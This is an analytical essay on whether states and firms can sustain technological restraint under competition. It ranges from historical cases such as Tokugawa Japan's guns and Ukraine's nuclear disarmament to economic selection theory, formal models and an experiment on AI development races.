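Waltz answered the objection that states seldom die by comparing the great powers to the large firms in a market with only a few sellers. Such firms rarely go bankrupt, but their fortunes rise and fall, and those with successful practices more often get to the top and stay there.

Rendall thinks this is a good reply but points out that it changes the meaning of fitness. A fit state is now one that is likely to become and remain a great power, rather than one that is likely to survive, and these goals can call for different policies. Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. "Expected" allows for luck, since a slow gazelle that happens to escape a lion is not fitter than a fast one that got caught. Influence differs from power because a state may leave its power unused, as the United States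 did between the world wars.

By this definition, a trait does not need to be common to matter. Giant retailers like Walmart shape the market despite being outnumbered by small shops. Similarly, a few large states can set the terms of world politics even if most countries behave differently.

Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands were once great powers that dropped out of the competition and survived, while some stronger states collapsed. Rendall's favourite comparison is between Sweden and Prussia. Sweden gave up its great-power ambitions after the seventeenth century and had about three hundred years of relative calm. Prussia rose through war and became Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up divided. Sweden is the better model for a government that wants security, and Prussia for one that wants influence. Rendall compares great-power politics to the high-stakes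 tables at a casino, which don't suit anyone who wants a steady income.

The four survivors are weaker evidence about technological restraint than they first appear. Sweden gave up its empire but kept a modern army, and later built its own fighter aircraft. Its case shows that a country can survive without great-power status, but not that it can survive without modern weapons. Rendall also chose countries that still exist. Poland was a major power in the seventeenth century too, but its neighbours later divided it up, and it disappeared as a state for over a hundred years. Geography explains much of the difference, since Poland lay between three ambitious powers and Sweden lay at the edge of the continent. Sweden's escape from conquest in the Second World War may also be weak evidence that its policy worked. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asked whether Sweden and Switzerland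 had really conducted their diplomacy so much better than Norway and Belgium, which Germany conquered.

Expected influence is also hard to measure separately from the influence a state ends up with. Rendall insists that the definition is not circular, since fitness is a tendency and not a result, but supports it with well-chosen cases rather than a statistical test. Some of the cases suggest that a state can exercise restraint without losing much influence. Germany today, for example, influences Europe mainly by non-military means.

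A state that adopts a source of power may not benefit from it for long. Mass nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe by letting the state draw far more soldiers and effort from its people. Germany copied it, united, and then eclipsed France. Rendall concludes that nationalism both raised and lowered France's influence. A country that introduces a new weapon can also lose influence if a rival with more people or more industry copies it and uses it better. But a third country that held back gains little from this, since it now faces two neighbours that have the weapon.

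### Reckless neighbours

If the most powerful states tend to be risk-takers, cautious states have to coexist with them. Waltz expected that threatened states would usually join forces against an aggressor, which would give some protection to a state that exercises restraint. He claimed to predict only broad outcomes, such as the formation of these coalitions, and not what any particular government would do.

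Mearsheimer denies that states' behaviour can be separated from international outcomes. He argues that the great powers' behaviour largely produces those outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict how they will behave cannot reliably predict whether a coalition will form in time to stop an aggressor. The European powers failed to stop Prussia during its three wars between 1864 and 1870, and Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to contain Germany in the 1930s. No effective coalition stopped Rome, or the state of Qin, which had conquered all its Chinese rivals by 221 BC.

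Mearsheimer concludes that when any neighbour might start a foolish war, a sensible state has reason to seek more power than it would need among sensible neighbours, and sometimes even to attack first. A missile that would seem unnecessary if every government were cautious may then seem essential. Mearsheimer also considers it reckless not to prepare against a dangerous rival, which could describe a state that forgoes a weapon it needs.

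Mearsheimer's argument explains why governments might fear restraint. It is weaker evidence that restraint is fatal, because he reasons from what a prudent state should do and does not compare how long better-armed and worse-armed states lasted. Efforts to gain a margin of safety can also increase the danger, since one state's extra weapons give other states a reason to acquire more.

### Selection inside states

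Rendall's other criticism of Waltz is that policies are chosen by leaders, who also face competition at home, rather than by states. Biologists had little evidence for selection among whole groups when Lewontin wrote. Such selection often fails because individuals that put their own interests first usually do better than those that make sacrifices for the group. Current theories of multilevel selection allow for competition both between and within groups, and which is stronger varies from case to case.

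The same conflict can keep states from using a source of power. After Napoleon, Europe's monarchs had seen how nationalism could strengthen an army, but it threatened their right to rule, so they pushed aside people who tried to exploit it and went without much of its strength for decades. Rendall attributes the eventual change not only to outside competition but also to the spread of liberalism and to governments' discovery, by the late nineteenth century, that they could turn national feeling to their own use. Nationalism then spread as it helped politicians at home and their states abroad.

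Rendall thinks democracy mostly has the opposite effect. Voters lose money and lives in wars, and most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining something new. They tend to reward politicians who offer security, even when a bolder policy would increase the country's influence. This preference for security could support technological restraint if the public sees a technology as a danger in itself, but it could equally end that restraint, because voters who fear a neighbour may demand the weapon their government has given up.

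Rendall uses differences in resources to explain why democracies that passed up chances for influence during the Cold War did not lose ground to authoritarian rivals that took them. The Soviet Union competed harder, but from a smaller economic base, and the Western democracies' greater productivity made up for their weaker efforts to expand. A rich country can therefore hold back in some areas without falling behind, provided that the technology it forgoes is not the main source of its wealth. If it is, the surplus that makes restraint possible will shrink along with the country's relative position.

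### Existence and influence

Of the mechanisms in Waltz's theory, only elimination threatens the existence of a state that exercises technological restraint. It happens only if a neighbour is able and willing to conquer the state, the missing technology would have changed the result, and no ally or other party intervenes. Those conditions were much more common before 1945 than they have been since. Emulation ends only the policy of restraint. Under selection for influence, as Rendall describes it, both the state and its policy can last for centuries.

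How much a state loses by not copying its rivals therefore depends heavily on its rank and location. A small country far from any rivalry has little influence to lose and is unlikely to be conquered, so it can forgo a powerful weapon without losing much. A buffer state is in danger mainly because its neighbours fear each other, and one more weapon may not save it. Great powers have the most influence to lose. If one of them gives up a technology that its rivals use to pull ahead, it may end up as safe and prosperous as Sweden, but with about as little influence over the leading powers.

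A state that cannot match the strongest powers can be in danger, because it depends on their willingness to leave it alone and has few ways to change their minds. Denmark, Norway and Sweden all declared neutrality in 1939. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940 but not Sweden, partly because Sweden was still selling it iron ore.

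## Historical cases of states that gave up a technology

Statistics on state death do not record which technologies a state had refused, so most of the evidence on technological restraint comes from individual histories. These histories are easier to compare if we ask in each case whether the government chose to forgo a technology it could have had, what advantage it gave up, what protected it while it held back, and how the restraint ended, if it has ended.

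### Tokugawa Japan and firearms

The best-known case is Japan, the subject of *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese matchlocks in the 1540s, and within a few decades armies had large numbers of them. Perrin argued that after 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword for more than two hundred years, until an American fleet arrived. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin also concluded that a country can be prosperous and civilised without economic growth, but the historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how the story proved that.

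Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018) collects their findings in an article that criticises Perrin's book and shares its title, *Giving Up the Gun*. An edict of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, but officials cared mainly about swords, because wearing a long and a short sword together marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. In 1687, villagers in Matsumoto, a regional lord's domain, had more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

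Japan restricted gun-making. In 1607 the Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, made Nagahama the only authorised centre of production, and it later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made anything. In Sakai, another centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 or fewer a year by about 1700. Gun designs hardly changed. When Dutch traders gave a shogun some flintlock pistols, he "was simply not interested", according to Perrin, whom the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*.

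The restraint was therefore only partly a choice. The shogunate wanted to stop regional lords from rearming, and had no objection to guns as such. Shoguns hunted with them and had them fired at New Year. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns served as anything from tools to regalia, depending on who owned them. Japan also had no serious war between 1638 and the last years of the shogunate, so there was little demand for better guns.

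Two things protected Japan during this time. The shogunate had the power to enforce its rules on the lords, whom it made spend much of their time in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. The sea and the distance from Europe also kept strong foreign rivals away. Japan is therefore good evidence that a government can freeze a technology among its own subjects for two centuries, but it provides little evidence about restraint among rivals.

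The freeze ended once rivals could reach Japan. Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in 1853 with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and returned the next year with a larger squadron to obtain a treaty that opened two ports. The shogunate was short of money and had to let the domains rearm, and in 1868 an alliance of domains overthrew it. The new government copied Western armies and industry so quickly that Japan defeated Russia in 1905. Japan survived as a state by emulating its rivals, although its ruling house lost power.

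Better muskets would probably not have kept Perry out. Japan lacked steamships, modern naval guns and the industry to make them, none of which existed anywhere when the shogunate began to restrict gunsmiths. Japan's limits on foreign trade and ocean-going ships may have harmed the country more than its limits on guns, because they cut it off from much of what Europeans were learning.

### Ming China and the ocean voyages

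Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He through South-East Asia and the Indian Ocean, some of them as far as East Africa. The court then chose to stop, since it still had the ships and sailors to continue, but it gave up less than popular accounts suggest. It ended state expeditions and let the skills for building such large ships decay, while Chinese merchants kept sailing to South-East Asia, often illegally before the court relaxed its ban on private trade in 1567.

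It is hard to say what advantage China gave up. The voyages brought prestige, tribute and luxury goods, but they were expensive, and China's most dangerous enemies were on land. In 1449 the Mongols captured the emperor. China's size and the lack of a strong naval rival protected it at sea for a long time. Ming fleets defeated Portuguese ships off the southern coast in 1521 and 1522, almost ninety years after the last voyage, and the Chinese then copied Portuguese cannon.

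The Ming dynasty fell in 1644 to a peasant rebellion, and the Manchus then invaded from the north-east. Ocean-going fleets would have helped little against either. People who treat the end of the voyages as a fatal mistake usually have in mind the Opium War of 1839–42, in which Britain defeated China with the help of steamships, but that war came four centuries later, under a different dynasty. The argument holds only if a China that kept sending out fleets would also have kept up with European shipbuilding throughout, which nobody can know.

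### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States announced on 25 November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. It chose to do this even though the programme was working. Britain had already given up such weapons and proposed a treaty to ban them. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection.

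At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. It also benefited from American knowledge that remained available after the United States gave up its weapons. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a visible forerunner in the American programme.

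The United States nevertheless lost little, because its nuclear weapons could already threaten the Soviet Union with destruction. The Soviet biological weapons were sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, and infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. America's allies may therefore have borne more of the risk than America did. The Soviet Union also kept the programme secret, so it could not use it to frighten anyone into concessions. It broke up in 1991 without having gained any visible advantage from the programme, although a major war might have changed that.

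The United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, but this did not lead the Soviet Union to stop its own programme, possibly because Soviet officials did not believe the American programme had ended. For more than a year after the 1969 announcement, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that these reports may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme continued. Leitenberg, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to continue.

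Outside pressure was no more effective. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to close the programme on as many as fifteen occasions in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin promised in 1992 to abolish it but left the same military officials in charge, and talks on inspections collapsed in 1996. In 2014 three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg could not say whether or when the programme had ended.

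### South Africa's six bombs

States rarely give up nuclear weapons once they have them. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) lists only four that have: South Africa, which built its own, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed.

President F.W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons and destroyed them (de Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). He said the government had decided in 1974 to build a small deterrent because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. Cuban troops began arriving in Angola the next year, and South Africa was too isolated to count on outside help. The government planned seven bombs and finished six. If the situation became desperate, it would reveal them privately to a power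 such as the United States, hoping to persuade it to intervene.

By the end of 1989 these dangers had largely passed. Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk said that the bombs had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, he ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors confirmed in 1993 that it had dismantled the programme. In return, the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

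De Klerk's speech is a politician's defence of his own decision, and others have suggested a different motive. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* raises the possibility that white officials did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs, which de Klerk denied. On either account, the government gave up little that it expected to need. No neighbour could have conquered South Africa, and none has tried. The restraint has lasted more than 35 years, through a complete change of government.

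### Ukraine's inheritance

Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory at the end of 1991, the third-largest arsenal in the world. The shorter-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992, leaving about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. The last warheads left in 1996. In exchange, Russia supplied reactor fuel to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the strategic warheads, and the United States paid to destroy the missiles and bombers. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it (Giacomo, 2022, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*). The memorandum did not specify what would happen if one of them broke its promises.

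Whether Ukraine exercised restraint in giving up its Soviet nuclear weapons depends on what it could have kept. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) debate this with Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a history of the episode, in *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*. Only the Russian president had the codes and equipment to launch the missiles, but Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, could veto a launch as long as the general in command stayed loyal. Kravchuk and the general shared a spoken code, and the general was not supposed to obey a launch order from Moscow without it. Ukrainian troops also guarded the stored warheads. Budjeryn had written that Moscow controlled the central storage sites, but corrected this after Pifer, a former American diplomat, questioned it.

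Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and taken full control of the arsenal within 12 to 18 months. Budjeryn's main objection is that Ukraine would then have struggled to maintain it, because warheads age and Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor produce plutonium to replace them. It had the expertise to build the necessary plants but not the money, and it got no further than a feasibility study. Both views could be right, since Ukraine might have gained control in 18 months and still been unable to maintain the arsenal for 30 years.

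Pifer thinks keeping the weapons would also have deprived Ukraine of its partnership with the United States and of Western aid and loans while its economy was shrinking. Disarmament seemed to support independence too. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would not have nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine’s Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* explains that some leaders saw Moscow's control of the missiles as a barrier to full independence. But in a 1993 poll that Euromaidan Press reports, 45.3% of respondents wanted nuclear status and 35% wanted disarmament.

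Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine gave up the warheads, few people in Kyiv expected a major war, and Pifer notes that the most outspoken supporter of keeping them seemed more concerned with deterring the United States than Russia. Russia's nuclear arsenal helped it by discouraging Western countries from sending troops. Budjeryn argues that if Russia had not had nuclear weapons, it would have fought a very different war or none.

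South Africa disarmed as its enemies were withdrawing, while Ukraine disarmed next to a much stronger neighbour, Russia, whose intentions later changed. Disarmament alone does not explain why Ukraine was later invaded and South Africa was not. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up their Soviet weapons, and Russia has not invaded them.

### Would the technology have changed the outcome?

A country can give up a technology and later suffer a defeat that the technology would not have prevented. The cases differ a good deal in whether the technology would have prevented a later defeat.

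| Case | What later tested the country | Would the technology have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Japan | American warships, 1853–54 | Better muskets probably not; steamships and industry perhaps |
| Ming China | Rebellion and invasion by land, 1644 | Almost certainly not |
| United States | No war with the Soviet Union | Probably not, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack |
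| South Africa | No invasion | No |
| Ukraine | Russian attacks in 2014 and 2022 | Possibly, if it had kept a working arsenal for two decades |

Only Ukraine gave up weapons that might plausibly have decided a later war. Even so, it is uncertain whether keeping its nuclear weapons would have helped, because Ukraine would have been poorer and more isolated if it had refused to disarm, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine gained control of them.

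In most of the other cases, restraint lasted because states lost little by it. This is partly because governments choose what to give up. The United States would have been much slower to renounce its nuclear weapons than its biological ones, and South Africa kept its bombs until it no longer felt threatened. These cases are therefore weak evidence about a technology that a country depends on for its survival or most of its wealth.

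### Which cases people remember

Restraint that ends in disaster attracts far more attention than restraint that does a state little harm. Sweden did years of research towards a nuclear bomb, dropped the idea in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Switzerland also considered building a bomb and decided against it. Neither country has been at war since, and their decisions are little known outside the field, unlike Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

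The historical record can badly exaggerate how often restraint fails if historians write about failures more often than successes. Suppose that 100 states each give up a weapon and that ten of them later suffer for it. If historians write about nine of the ten failures but only nine of the 90 successes, half the recorded cases will be failures, although the true rate is 10%. Counting every success would make restraint look safer than it is, because many states gave up weapons they did not need, and their survival is not evidence that giving up a useful weapon is safe.

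Enomoto suggests that Perrin's book about Japan giving up guns appealed in the 1970s to readers who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Supporters of gun control later used the story as a model, while opponents used it to argue that such controls suit only a dictatorship. Both sides accepted an account that historians of Japan had shown to be largely untrue. Modern Japan's strict gun laws began with the American-led occupation after 1945, when the victors disarmed the population.

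### What a few cases can say about long periods

The United States has gone without a class of weapon for more than half a century, while a rival built it, and has not lost its position as a great power. This one example is enough to disprove the claim that competition always defeats states that exercise restraint. Ukraine's case shows that promises without any means of enforcement can fail within twenty years. Neither case is enough to estimate the rate at which restraint ends.

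American restraint on biological weapons has lasted 57 years and South African restraint on nuclear weapons 36 years, a total of 93 country-years in which neither policy has ended. If restraint had a constant risk r of ending each year, the chance of such a run would be (1 − r)^93, which is 91% for a risk of 0.1% a year and still about 5% for a risk of 3.2%. The two cases therefore cannot rule out either level of risk with much confidence, though a country's chance of keeping its restraint for two centuries would be 82% at the lower risk and less than 1 in 600 at the higher. The cases are also in the sample partly because they have lasted.

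The risk will also probably change over time, because the value of a forgone technology can change. Around 1700, Europe had little advantage over Japan beyond a better firing mechanism for muskets. By 1853 the gap included steam power, iron foundries and long-range naval guns. An observer judging Japan's policy by its first hundred years would have had no reason to expect this.

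## Firms that hold back in a market

Firms fail far more often than states, so if competition removes actors that hold back, the effect should be easiest to see in markets. Waltz's argument about states also grew out of earlier work on firms.

### Economic natural selection

By the 1940s economists had plenty of evidence that managers did not, and often could not, calculate the prices and output that would maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economics did not need to assume they did. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners. Rendall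 quotes a similar image from the economist Stephen Enke, in which the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night are no cleverer than the ones dying outside.

Milton Friedman used the idea to defend standard economics. He argued that if competition is intense enough, only firms close to the maximum profit last, so economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian himself made the weaker claim that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, and that whether it makes one depends on how it compares with its actual rivals. A firm far from the maximum can therefore survive if its rivals do no better. On Alchian's account, a bank that refuses to use AI can last as long as it covers its costs, perhaps because its rivals use AI badly, whereas on Friedman's it would fail if refusing lowered its profit by more than a little.

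Selection can change an industry even if no firm changes its policy. Alchian supposes that wages rise and every employer tells a survey that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often, so the industry's average labour per machine falls. Similarly, refusing to use a technology might cost a firm nothing at first but could ruin it after a change in wages or energy prices.

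Luck makes individual cases hard to interpret. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. So a cautious company that has lasted a century may not have been helped by its caution. To find out, one would need to know how many similar companies started and what happened to the rest.

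Alchian also expected a great deal of imitation. Managers rarely know which of a rival's practices made it successful, so they copy whatever successful firms have in common, such as their mark-ups and advertising budgets. Restraint could disappear from an industry this way even if it cost firms nothing, because the market leader did not practise it. A leader that practised restraint might spread it just as easily.

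### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose criticized the analogy between market competition and natural selection in 1952. Animals produce more young than can survive, but Penrose pointed out that nothing ensures a similar surplus of firms. She also thought it plain from observation that competition is rarely fierce enough to leave only the best-adapted firms. A firm with an expensive principle can last for decades in an industry that few newcomers enter.

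Penrose also complained that talk of natural selection leaves out what people in business intend and makes the growth of firms seem inevitable. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, thinks later readers have neglected this complaint. Penrose cited John D. Rockefeller, who compared the growth of a large business to breeding a prize rose, which requires the gardener to sacrifice the early buds around it. Late in life she became friendlier to evolutionary economics.

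Penrose's first objection weakens Friedman's version more than Alchian's, which never required firms to be the best. Her second implies that restraint could be easier or harder to sustain. Managers who see a rival gaining can lobby for a law that binds everyone or find customers who value their restraint. But a manager looking for profit may also abandon a costly principle long before it would have bankrupted the firm.

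### What markets reward

A firm that gives up a technology usually produces less from the same labour and materials. Whether this threatens its survival depends on how closely profit follows productivity, and the more productive firm is not always the more profitable one. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where data on each producer's prices and quantities were available separately. Most earlier research had measured productivity by revenue, which combines how much a plant makes with how much it charges. Foster and colleagues found that physically productive plants tended to charge lower prices, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Efficiency and demand therefore had separate effects on survival, and measuring productivity by revenue had obscured how strong each effect was.

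Suppose two plants use identical inputs. One makes 100 units and sells them at £10, for £1,000. The other makes 90 and sells them at £12, for £1,080. The second plant is less productive but more profitable, so selection on profit favours it. A firm that loses a tenth of its output by refusing a technology can therefore make up for the loss if its customers will pay a fifth more.

Market power can also protect a firm. Suppose a product costs £80 to make and sells for £100, and a new technology cuts the cost to £70. If the price stays at £100, a firm that refuses the technology still earns £20 on each sale. If rivals cut the price to £75, the firm loses £5 on each sale and has to adopt the technology or leave the market. A patent, loyal customers or a product too heavy to transport far can keep the price up. Even then, rivals that use the technology earn £30 per sale and have more to spend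 on research or on buying competitors. Large firms can also afford to refuse technologies that were never central to their business. IBM, which made most of its money elsewhere, stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software in 2020.

A reputation for restraint helps a firm only if customers care about the restraint and can check it. Customers cannot easily tell, for example, which of two AI developers tested its model more carefully. If they can't tell, a careless firm can make the same promises as a careful one and charge the same price.

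Liability makes the technology more expensive for firms that use it. The American company Johns-Manville sold asbestos products for about a century before lawsuits over the diseases they caused drove it into bankruptcy in 1982. A competitor that had refused to use asbestos in the 1930s would have had to survive for half a century before the courts removed its rival's advantage.

### When refusing a stronger AI system pays

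Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm for which security risk can make a more capable AI system a bad investment. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d

θ is the system's capability, μ is how well the firm has prepared its staff and procedures, and λ is how damaging a security breach would be. The first two terms give the benefit of AI minus the costs of reorganising work around it. The third is the expected loss from breaches, which is the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems access to more data and more authority to act before they have built proper controls, so the damage rises with capability.

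If λ is at most 1, a more capable system never lowers profit. If λ is above 1, profit falls as capability rises until θ = λ, then rises. Choi illustrates this with four industries, setting λ in proportion to the average cost of a data breach in each. A firm in each industry chooses between an old system with a capability of 0.5 and a new one with a capability of 2. The last column below, calculated from the same formulas, shows how capable the new system must be before the firm does better by switching.

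| Industry | λ | Profit with old system | Profit with new system | Capability at which switching pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Any improvement |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | 1.8 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | 2.2 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

The healthcare firm more than doubles its profit by keeping the old system. It sacrifices little, because the new system would not have made it stronger. The first of the five premises therefore fails. But refusing to upgrade will cost the firm money once a system with a capability above 4.5 becomes available, or once the firm lowers λ by improving its controls.

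The numbers illustrate the model and do not estimate real profits. The model also leaves out competitors, but Choi notes that a firm might adopt the new system anyway if its rivals had solved their security problems and were using it. Breaches often harm customers and business partners too, so a firm that considers only its own losses may deploy more AI than is good for everyone else.

### A model of the race to build AI

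In the markets described so far, a firm that falls behind can still sell something. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models of competition to build AI, n teams race for a single prize. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

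A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e on average, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The reduction also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose this level, or full safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

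Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

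In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes more risk when a rival is close behind. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, which is one reason Armstrong and colleagues favour joint projects and shared discoveries.

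The model explains why a careful team loses to an equally able but careless one, but every team in it has to take part. A team that chooses s = 1 still builds AI, only slowly and safely, which is safe use rather than restraint. The race also ends when the first AI is built, so the model doesn't show whether a losing team would survive, catch up or take over the market later.

### An experiment with 338 players

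Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis after dropouts, failed comprehension tests and missing data. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

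Unsafe moves also brought higher immediate earnings. If both players chose safe moves in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe moves, each earned 2. If only one chose an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. At the end of the game, the player who was further ahead won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or each player in a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned in the game. The probability of this loss was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

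Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%. It was more common at 10%, but the researchers added that group after their model had failed to predict how the first participants behaved.

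The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe moves tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and has only a 10% chance of losing everything, even in the 90% group. That player's expected payoff rises to about 99 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. For a player who had just made a safe move, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.9. Players who made an unsafe move in the first round also tended to make more of them later.

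The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe move, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The opponent's influence was also smaller in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. In that analysis, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds of a player moving unsafely by only about 1.3, just short of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

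Every participant had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. It cannot show that competition caused the unsafe play, since unsafe moves paid better in every round. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, unlike the disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that copies successful strategies. When players reliably copied higher-earning strategies, always playing unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent's last move, and at 90% it was to start with a safe move and then copy. Always playing safe did not do best at any of the three levels. However, in the version that best matched the participants' behavior, imitation was weak enough for many losing strategies to persist, with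 a player copying someone who earned 50 units more only about 62% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency between competitors, but in the 2013 model, information makes the race more dangerous. Both can be right if companies can verify one another's precautions without learning how close the race is, though in practice an inspector who sees the precautions will often learn that too.

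### AI companies in 2026

AI companies made several decisions in 2026 to hold back, or to stop promising to. In February Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what rivals did, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). Those commitments were about as close as a leading AI company has come to binding itself to restraint. The decision resembles emulation, since the policy ended while the company carried on. It does not show that keeping the promise would have ruined Anthropic. No leading company has gone through a long pause while its rivals continued, so nobody knows how much one would harm the company.

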